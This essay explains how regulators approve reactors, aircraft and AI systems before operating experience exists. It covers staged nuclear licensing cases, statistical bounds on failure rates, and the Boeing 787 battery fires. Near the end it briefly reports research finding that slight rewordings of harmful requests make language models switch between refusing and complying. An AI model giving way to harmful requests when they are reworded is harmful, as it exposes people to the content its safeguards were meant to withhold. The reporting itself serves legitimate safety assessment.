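# Staged and conditional approval of safety-critical systems before a track record exists

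## What approval before a track record means

Staged and conditional approval are two ways for regulators to permit a safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, an aircraft, a drug or an advanced AI model, before it has a track record. A track record means experience of the system, or of the organisation behind it, in real operation. Operation gives the best evidence that a system is safe, but the system needs permission to operate. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence, chiefly calculations, tests of parts, experience with similar systems and checks on how people did the work.

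Even an industry with some experience can lack a track record for a new system, because past operation counts only as far as the new system resembles the old one. In 1979 Commissioner Gilinsky of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, told a House subcommittee that "everything cannot be tested" and that assurance had to come partly from analysis and experiments on components. His testimony appears in *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. Reactors had by then run for about four hundred years in total, but a witness in the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident pointed out that builders had moved to larger sizes so fast that the newer plants amounted to "a generation of prototypes".

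### The main terms

Under staged approval, a regulator gives permission in steps, each of which allows more activity and requires its own finding. A US reactor, for example, can need one finding before construction and another before operation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license*, an applicant in a contested case may also ask for an intermediate licence to test the plant at up to 1 percent of full power. Conditional approval lasts only while the holder meets stated conditions, or until promised evidence arrives. Under the same regulation, for example, if some construction items remain unfinished, the licence must limit operation as necessary to keep the public safe until the work is complete.

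Reasonable assurance is the US nuclear standard for a safety finding. It means justified confidence in safe operation, without proof that no defect exists. In *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews*, a memo to NRC staff working on new reactors, Brown (2018) described it as "confidence based on a reasonable review". He wrote that reviewers who see that a design is well within a regulatory limit need not ask for details that would barely change the margin, but that when the margin is thin, they should look more closely and probably run some calculations of their own.

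*Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US nuclear quality rule, defines quality assurance (QA) as the "planned and systematic actions necessary to provide adequate confidence" that a part will perform satisfactorily in service. For example, a second engineer might check the first engineer's stress calculation. Quality records, such as a signed inspection sheet for a weld, are the documents showing that qualified people did, inspected and accepted the work.

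An audit examines whether an organisation's controls exist, are followed and work. An auditor might pick thirty welds and ask whether each welder held a valid qualification on the day. An inspection is a direct check of the work, the product or the records by a regulator or its agent. For example, an NRC inspector might visit the site and examine one of those welds. Appendix B also uses "inspection" for the company's own checks of its work, so the word alone does not show whether the regulator or the company did the checking.

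### Designs, products and processes

A regulator can approve a design, a finished product or an organisation's way of working, and each kind of approval needs different evidence.

To approve a design, the regulator needs reasons to think that anything built to it would be safe. These come from analysis and tests, sometimes of a prototype under the worst conditions the designers allowed for. To approve a finished product, the regulator needs measurements, test results and construction records showing that this particular reactor or aircraft matches the approved design and works. To approve a process, it needs evidence about the organisation: written procedures, trained staff, and audits showing that people follow the procedures when the regulator isn't present.

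In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design with a type certificate and its manufacturing with a separate production certificate, according to *How it Works*, the agency's outline of aircraft certification. The FAA audits the maker's quality system before granting a production certificate. The holder may then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Approval of the process thus replaces a fresh examination of every product, which is reasonable because the factory is duplicating a design that the agency has already approved.

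Process certification supports much less without an approved design behind it. For example, a company can hold a certificate that its management system meets ISO 22000, an international standard for managing food safety. *Joint IAF ISO Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, from the standards body and the association of accreditation bodies, states that such a certificate does not certify the food. The certificate also does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product, or that anyone has verified its full compliance with the law. A certified process gives some confidence in its product, and how much depends on how tightly the process determines that product.

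### No experience, or unverified records

A regulator can lack two kinds of evidence before approval, and people often confuse them. The first is operating experience. If no reactor of a given design has ever run, nobody knows how it behaves over ten years, and studying the existing records more carefully won't provide the answer. The second is verification of existing records. For example, the builder has inspected the welds and filed the inspection sheets, but no independent person has checked that the sheets are complete and true.

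A gap in experience also needs a different remedy from unverified records. Only operation can fully close the gap, although experience from elsewhere can narrow it. In 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors reuse analysis and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, some commenters objected that the demonstration projects work to different risk thresholds and that parts of the data may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently. Reviewers can check unverified records before the plant starts by reading them, comparing a sample with the hardware and interviewing the people who signed them, though this takes time and staff.

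An applicant who says that some uncertainty is unavoidable in a new technology may be right about missing operating experience but wrong about missing records. The opposite mistake is to treat complete records as a substitute for operating experience, since good records show that the builder followed the drawings but not that the drawings were right.

The two gaps also interact. Brown reminded his reviewers that every finding behind a licence assumes compliant construction and operation. A safety analysis describes the plant as designed, so it applies to the actual plant only if the builders followed that design. If nobody has verified the construction records, even an excellent analysis may not apply to the plant that was built.

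### Appendix B and its records requirement

Appendix B dates from 1970, and the NRC last amended it in March 2026. Its eighteen criteria range from organisation and design control to corrective action and audits, and they apply to the parts of a plant that prevent serious accidents or limit their consequences. The applicant may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it. The people who do this work must be able to raise problems and be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

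Criterion XVII sets out what the applicant must keep: operating logs; the results of reviews, inspections, tests, audits and materials analyses; the monitoring of work performance; and related data such as the qualifications of personnel, procedures and equipment. An inspection or test record must at a minimum identify

- the inspector or the person who recorded the data,
- the type of observation,
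- the results and whether they were acceptable,
- the action taken on any deficiency.

People must also be able to identify and retrieve the record later. Someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. Documents showing that a purchased part meets its specification must be at the site before anyone installs or uses the part. Each item needs a part number, serial number or heat number (which identifies the batch of metal it came from), either on the item or in records traceable to it.

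A missing inspection record can matter even if the hardware is sound. Suppose a welder makes a perfect joint in a pipe, concrete then covers the pipe, and the inspection record is lost. The joint is no weaker, but the regulator has to find that construction conforms to the application and can no longer inspect the joint. When the finished item can't be inspected, Appendix B requires monitoring of the methods, equipment and personnel instead, and the record of that monitoring is nearly all the evidence there will ever be.

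Records also limit the damage when something goes wrong later. If a batch of steel proves defective, investigators can use its heat number to find the parts made from it. Without that number, every part of that type is suspect. A gap in the file is also evidence about the organisation, since an inspector who skipped one record may have skipped the inspection too, and perhaps others.

A missing record does not always prevent approval. *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Young, 1983), filed in the licensing case over the Byron plant in Illinois, relied on an earlier appeal board ruling about the Indian Point plant in New York. The board held that whether an outstanding deficiency bars a licence depends on its significance, and that it can do so when it breaches a criterion the applicant has to satisfy. The board also accepted that no QA programme, however thorough,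 can rule out errors. This seems the right reading of reasonable assurance. A missing record removes one ground for confidence, but the applicant may be able to supply another by retesting the part or replacing it.

A pending proposal would make the strictness of the quality rule depend on whether a track record exists. On 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine, the NRC issued a package of licensing changes that includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Only repeat plants whose safety equipment is unchanged from the first plant of the kind could use it. It might also end the need for the NRC to oversee suppliers. The NRC's independent expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found Appendix T adequate in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee suggested that the NRC reconsider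 the restriction so that first plants could use Appendix T too, partly to spare suppliers from running two quality programmes. The suggestion is reasonable if the written requirements are equivalent, as the NRC staff told the committee. It is less persuasive on supplier oversight, because a first plant has no earlier unit whose performance could make up for records the regulator has not checked.

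### Who takes part in a US licensing case

The Byron case also shows the roles in a contested proceeding. The applicant, a utility called Commonwealth Edison, carried the burden of showing that it should receive a licence. The NRC's technical staff review an application, publish a safety evaluation and then argue their own position at the hearing. Intervenors are outside parties admitted to the hearing, usually to oppose the licence. Most people who seek a hearing live or work near the plant, according to the NRC's *The Hearing Process*.

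An intervenor has to put forward a contention, a specific objection that the licensing board agrees to hear. At Byron, one contention was that the company lacked the ability or the willingness to maintain a QA programme that met Appendix B. Three former construction workers testified about defects. NRC inspectors largely substantiated the allegations of only one, a contractor's QA inspector whose complaints included fraudulent sign-offs by inspectors. The staff advised the board, which would make the decision, that corrective action had dealt with the substantiated problems and that the company was fit to operate the plant.

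A licensing board usually consists of three administrative judges: a lawyer and two technical experts, according to the NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities*. They are NRC employees but independent of the NRC staff. In older cases, the losing side could appeal to an appeal board. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, created these boards in 1972, and the NRC abolished them effective 30 June 1991. Appeals now go to the NRC's appointed heads, known as the Commission, and then to the federal courts of appeals.

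The NRC's new hearing rules apply to cases it announces on or after 3 December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), intervenors must identify the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether they object to something inadequate in the application or something missing from it. The NRC expects the more complex hearings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months.

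### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The exact definition varies by law. A safety framework is such a company's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It might list the tests the company runs for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches a given level of ability.

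A safety framework describes a process, so a certificate that a developer follows its framework is process certification, whichever body the law allows to issue it. The comparison with an aircraft factory is limited because a factory with a production certificate makes copies of an approved design, whereas a developer's next model may have abilities that its last one lacked. Both gaps in evidence are also present. Nobody can know before release how a model will behave with hundreds of millions of users. The developer's test logs already exist, and outsiders could check them before release if they had access.

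### The costs of the two errors

A regulator deciding before a track record exists can approve something unsafe or withhold something safe. A little arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *H* the net harm from approving it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Approval is worthwhile on balance when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when

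*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, the regulator should approve only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below one in a thousand. If harm and benefit are equal, a chance below one half is low enough. Regulators seldom have numbers this precise, and many would give extra weight to harms that fall on people who never agreed to the risk. But the formula explains why the same evidence might be enough for a drug for dying patients and fall far short for a reactor near a city.

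It also explains why staged approval is attractive. A reactor limited to 1 percent of power builds up much less radioactive material, so *H* is smaller and a regulator can tolerate a larger *p*. The tests at that stage also improve the estimate of *p* for the next decision. Outright refusal produces no operating experience, so a regulator who wrongly refuses a system may never find out, whereas an accident may reveal a wrongful approval.

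People weigh the errors differently. Supporters of the 2026 rule on demonstration data said the traditional licensing routes were slow and expensive, while opponents feared it would provide a way around independent civilian oversight. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards welcomed justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities.

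One drawback of staged approval is that the balance shifts toward approval as work proceeds. Even if the decision ignores money already spent, as it should, *B* is larger at the end than at the beginning, because a finished plant needs only permission to start producing power, while an unbuilt one still has its whole cost ahead. Doubt that would have stopped the project before construction can therefore look acceptable once the plant is built. Opponents of a plant in Indiana raised this concern in the *Porter County* case in 1979. The federal appeals court conceded that a plant's completion might sometimes create practical pressure to approve it, but refused to presume that the NRC would therefore fail in its duty.

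## Working out what can be known before operation

Before approving a system, a regulator needs some estimate of how often it will fail. Tests are the most direct evidence, and simple algebra is enough to work out how much a given number of successful tests can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *r* of failing in every trial, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on the others. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken run of successes, set this probability to 5 percent:

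(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* failure-free trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if an emergency generator starts 300 times without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. The rule also works for hours of operation if failure is equally likely in every hour. A single failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

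*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. People often misread this as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the tests began.

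### Sampling records

The same algebra applies when a reviewer draws quality records at random and finds nothing wrong with them. The smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05 is 59, so 59 sound records give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the whole file is sound. In a file of 100,000 records, that bound still allows up to 5,000 bad ones.

Establishing a tighter limit takes much more work. The reviewer has to check around 3,000 records to be 95 percent confident that the file contains no more than about 100 bad ones, and 95,000 to be equally confident that it contains none.

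Bad records also tend to cluster. If one dishonest inspector signed 2 percent of the sheets, a random sample of 59 would miss that inspector's work about 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who samples by inspector, as in the later reinspection at Byron, is more likely to find it. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor sampling an AI developer's release decisions, although there may be few enough to read them all.

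### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, which regulators interpret as fewer than one per billion flight hours. This limit is less strict than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. An airliner has many systems that must meet it, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that just one system with that failure rate has about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years.

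By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of at most one per billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. A thousand copies of the system running continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate them.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

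Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment on one program. According to the trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs rarely, and a flight control system typically receives ten or more every second.

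Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (the probabilities an observer assigns to different failure rates before the test) and updates it with the results. Suppose the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the probability of lasting at least another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

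When the future period *t* equals the failure-free record *t*₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. For even odds of another billion hours, it needs a record of a billion hours. Better prior knowledge can help, but an observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts.

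A system may well meet the target even though tests can't show this in advance. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes two ways regulators have responded. Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developers followed demanding practices, and do not ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing.

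The British approach is feasible partly because each system has a lower reliability target to meet. Littlewood and Strigini cited a British guideline under which nobody could assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and a test team can run that many. The plant relies on separate safety systems for the rest of its protection. Engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, though, because programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

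### Extending operation in stages

A regulator can also use the rule of three to decide how long each stage of a staged approval can be. After *n* failure-free hours, the bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so the bound on expected failures in the next *m* hours is about 3*m*/*n*. If the next stage is a tenth as long as the record so far, that bound is 0.3. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the regulator could allow another 100, and if those passed without failure, another 110.

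An expected 0.3 failures means a chance of up to 26 percent of at least one failure. This is acceptable only if a failure at that stage would do limited harm, as in a reactor's low-power tests. If a failure would do more harm, the stage should be shorter. A stage a hundredth as long as the record lowers the bound on expected failures to 0.03.

Progress is also slow, since a record that grows by a tenth at each stage takes 73 stages to grow a thousandfold. The bound covers only one stage at a time, and the risk accumulates across stages. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge, the system has a 91 percent chance of getting through any one stage but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all 73. Staging limits exposure while the regulator is learning, but it doesn't make the system safer.

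Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of further operation that keeps the probability of a mishap below a chosen limit. They applied it to fleets of self-driving vehicles and pointed out that a growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If the number of vehicles doubles, the fleet covers the permitted miles in half the time. A regulator who sets only a date for the next review therefore does not limit the risk, because the fleet may grow before then.

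### Evidence from design and process

In Bayesian inference, a regulator's knowledge of the design, the developers' methods and similar products belongs in the prior. But the usual calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. Many assessors instead choose a probability distribution that is mathematically convenient, and their conclusion may then depend on that choice.

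In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value, instead of a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then uses whichever prior fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

The average American driver is involved in about one death per hundred million miles. A study by the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe. Bishop and colleagues report that this falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average American driver.

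The saving is easy to check. The least favourable prior assumes that the car is either exactly a hundred times safer than the target (90 percent) or only just worse than the target (10 percent), where testing is least likely to expose it. The safer car has about a 99 percent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, and the worse car about 50 percent. The updated confidence is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

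Driving 69 million miles raises the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so the final figure depends almost entirely on whether the initial 90 percent was justified.

A developer's past success is only modest evidence that a new system will achieve the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is therefore one in twelve. This estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that each earlier product achieved its required reliability, which few developers can show.

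Doubt about the safety argument can therefore matter far more than the failure rate the argument claims to establish. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, gave an example in which assessors are 99 percent confident that the probability of an accident on each use is at most one in a billion. If they are wrong, it is at most one in a thousand. The overall bound is

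0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or ten thousand times the claimed figure. Claiming one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Reducing the 1 percent doubt would, and so would limiting how bad things could get if the claim were wrong.

Safe operation also lowers the bound, but gradually. Assessors who start with 80 percent confidence in a figure of one in 100,000 need 1,000 accident-free uses to justify a bound of one in 10,000. These starting numbers are illustrative. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often and how badly real safety claims have proved wrong.

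Defenders of process-based approval can point to aviation, where, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under the industry's main software standard. But Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an aircraft whose safety assessment was badly wrong. Both observations can be true because software can fully meet a specification that is itself dangerous.

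### When a record stops applying

All these calculations assume that future operation will resemble the trials. If conditions change, the old record loses much of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area where 9 percent of scenarios are adverse, down from 14 percent. Even though the new area is easier, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area could replace only about 120 in the new one.

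A new version of the system raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the system. The strictest response is to restart the record after every change, but a product updated weekly would then never build up much of one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry over some evidence from the old version. One of them assumes that the change was an improvement, which is often uncertain.

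Trials may also depend on each other. A team that runs ten scenarios a hundred times each has 1,000 results, but if the repetitions are nearly identical, it has only about ten independent trials. The bound is then close to 3/10 rather than 3/1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which allows for doubt about independence, found that a record with some failures can let confidence in a bound approach certainty. Failures can help because a perfect record could also come from repeating the same easy test.

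### The Boeing 787 battery

When the FAA approved the Boeing 787 in 2011, it accepted a battery failure estimate based on data from a different setting. The aircraft used large lithium-ion batteries, with which commercial aviation had little experience. GS Yuasa, which made the cells, had no service history for them, so it used data from about 14,000 of its similarly designed industrial cells, which had no reported failures. According to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing concluded that a cell would vent (release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours.

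On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another battery failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours is 0.0052. When the expected number is this small, the probability of two or more events is about half the square of that number. Here that is 0.0000135, or roughly 1 in 70,000, so bad luck is a very poor explanation. The observed rate was about one event in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction.

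The choice of statistical formula accounts for little of the gap. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), which covers the second event, states that the manufacturer calculated the rate from zero failures at 60 percent confidence, which gives an upper bound of about 0.92/*n*. Using 95 percent confidence would have raised the predicted rate about threefold, and it would still have been more than a hundred times too low.

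The assumption that cells in an aircraft would fail at the same rate as cells in industrial use proved wrong. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two environments or how the cells were charged and discharged in each. Aircraft batteries, for example, go through repeated changes of altitude, which the industrial cells never experienced. A longer industrial record, even one without failures, would not have revealed a fault caused only by flight conditions.

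Investigators never established which difference mattered. The Japan Transport Safety Board suspected low temperatures because all three battery failures, the third in January 2014, happened in midwinter. The NTSB also found that the factory's inspections could not reliably detect manufacturing defects that might cause a short circuit.

Boeing and its suppliers also wrongly assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the rest. They relied on a 2006 test in which engineers drove a nail through a cell and the neighbouring cells did not vent. From that single success, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below 95 percent. The companies told the NTSB that they had done other such tests on whole batteries, but could not document them.

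The test conditions were also too mild. The engineers tested a preproduction battery below its maximum operating temperature and without the ground wire that connects it to the aircraft. When Japanese investigators later tested three batteries, the failure spread in the two with a ground wire but not in the one without.

Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed these weaknesses, although the draft guidance Boeing was using called for extra conservatism when critical data could not be fully justified. The FAA grounded the American 787s, and Boeing added insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. In the 2014 event, one cell vented, the other seven kept working, and the enclosure kept the escaping fluid out of the cabin. The enclosure protected the aircraft even though nobody knew the true failure rate, and the fleet had by then recorded three events in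 less than 250,000 hours, a rate still far above the prediction.

### A proposal for certifying AI statistically

Levy and Perl propose a similar kind of statistical evidence for AI systems. They argue that current AI laws and frameworks require developers to control risk but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set that rate and define the conditions the system must handle. For an automatic braking system, these might include glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.

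A tester would then take images that the system classifies correctly, alter each one at random within the permitted conditions, and record the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. Averaging these estimates over many images and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is within the authority's limit.

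The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside body could use it. The authority would also have to state an acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, which would make it harder to adjust the standard to suit the product.

The main problem is the limit in Levy and Perl's braking example, one failure in a billion operating hours. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error. For a margin of error *d* at 99 percent confidence, the required sample is ln(100)/(2*d*²). A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. A margin of one in a thousand requires only 2.3 million images, so the method is practical for modest targets.

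The bell curve doesn't solve this problem, because a curve that fits thousands of ordinary scores may be badly wrong about one-in-a-billion cases. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which the method estimated how well language models coped with typing errors. Its estimates, at about 94 percent, were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That error is small for failures that happen 6 percent of the time, but it is more than a million times the braking limit. The scores in such tests also often weren't normally distributed, and Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate when they aren't.

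The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the defined range. It would also leave out mistakes on unaltered images, because the tester starts with images the system already classifies correctly. A material update would require a new test. Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and call for a trial on a real deployed system.

Defining the conditions would be harder still for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that users might ask, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a camera's view might deteriorate. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A failure rate measured on one set of requests may therefore not hold when those requests are slightly reworded.

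## Dividing a reactor approval into stages

A company needs permission to build a new reactor before anyone can test or run it, and often before its engineers have finished the design. US law lets construction begin on a provisional judgement about safety and leaves the final judgement until the plant is nearly ready to run. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1961 in a case about a reactor near Detroit.

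### The fast reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of electric utilities and equipment makers, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. This relatively new type of reactor uses high-speed neutrons and produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The government's advisory committee on reactor safety was at best noncommittal about the reactor, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) nevertheless issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

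The permit let the company build the reactor but not run it. Before running it, the company would have to submit a final report showing reasonable assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public.

Three trade unions objected, and the AEC held hearings in 1957. In its final decision, in May 1959, the AEC kept the permit in force. It acknowledged that nobody had positively established that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. The AEC expected research and experience with other fast reactors to settle the question before the company finished building. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk.

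The unions then took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which set the permit aside by a two-to-one vote in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that a prediction about future research was not such a finding. They also held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to approve a reactor at a site with about two million people living within 30 miles.

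The judges also worried about money. The company expected to spend $44 million, and the AEC thought the true cost would probably be higher. The judges wrote that once so much had been spent, the pressure to allow operation without adequate assurance "will be great and may be irresistible". Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same concern when Congress debated the law in 1954. He withdrew his amendment after the bill's manager told him that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent.

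Judge Burger, dissenting, replied that building a reactor without running it exposed nobody to radiation. He added that the investors knew they were gambling and that the courts could examine any later operating licence strictly. He conceded that in a mature industry such as broadcasting, a large investment might subtly influence a regulator, but he could not believe that AEC members would approve a dangerous reactor to save $40 or $50 million. This distinction is not very convincing, because officials would still feel the pressure even though they have more reason to resist it when lives are at stake.

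### The Supreme Court's decision

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in June 1961, with two justices dissenting. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, pointed out that under the statute a company first gets a construction permit, then builds the reactor, then applies to operate it. The statute requires a positive safety finding before operation but doesn't specify the finding needed before construction. An AEC regulation filled this gap by allowing a provisional permit if the AEC had enough information for reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed". The AEC would judge the final design later.

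Brennan thought the regulation was sensible because reactor technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve a problem during construction. The AEC had also described its procedure to Congress's atomic energy committee many times, and the committee had never suggested changing it. But before construction, the AEC had to make some finding about safe operation as well as safe construction, and it had done so.

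The government and the company both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment when it decided on an operating licence. The company was building at its own risk. To run the reactor, it would need a full safety report, a public report from the advisory committee and a hearing at which the unions could object. It could then raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The Court refused to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers or that these safeguards would fail.

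Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the AEC had to make the safety finding before construction. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He argued that officials may want to rescue the investment and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". He called the majority's reading of the law "a light-hearted approach" to what he considered the most dangerous process ever conceived.

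Douglas was worried about how officials behave, and Brennan's answer covers only what they may lawfully consider. A commissioner can obey the rule against counting the investment and still read ambiguous evidence more generously because a finished plant is waiting. A court would have trouble detecting this, since it sees only the reasons the agency gives. But Douglas's reading would have made the AEC wait for the experiments before allowing any construction, and the agency estimated that doing both at once would save several years.

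The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, received an operating licence. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

### What each approval requires

The current rules still follow the pattern the Court approved. The table compares the main findings for a construction permit with those for an operating licence. The construction permit findings come from FindLaw's text of the regulation and the permit for the Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, and the operating licence findings come from the Code of Federal Regulations.

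| Subject | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The applicant has described the proposed design and its major safety features. Other details can reasonably wait for the final safety report. | The applicant has submitted the complete final safety report, and the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety. |
| Open safety questions | A research programme is reasonably designed to resolve them, and there is reasonable assurance that it will do so by the latest completion date. | No separate finding, but the answers must support the safety finding. |
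| Construction | None yet to judge. | The plant is substantially complete and conforms to the permit, the application and the law. |
| Safety | The company can build and operate the plant at the site without undue risk. | There is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and will comply with the rules. |
| Applicant | Technically and financially qualified to build. | Technically and financially qualified to operate, although an electric utility needs no financial finding. |

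The phrase "reasonable assurance" appears in both columns but covers different things in each. For a construction permit, part of the assurance is that research will answer the open questions in time, so a good research plan can serve as evidence before there are any results. For an operating licence, the regulator has to judge the final design and the plant as built. The AEC said in the Detroit case that it would demand a higher degree of assurance at the second stage, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

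As in the Indian Point case, an NRC appeal board held in its 1983 decision on the Callaway plant in Missouri that construction defects need not bar a licence.

A construction permit also does not approve any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the permit grants it. Applicants can therefore choose how much uncertainty to accept. Getting a feature approved early makes a later surprise less likely, but requires the applicant to finish that part of the design sooner.

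### Combined licences and ITAAC

Under two-step licensing, companies designed their plants as they built them, and the NRC kept adding requirements as the plans changed. As a result, nearly every American reactor was one of a kind, which made it difficult to verify each plant's safety or apply lessons from one plant to another. The D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) gives this history.

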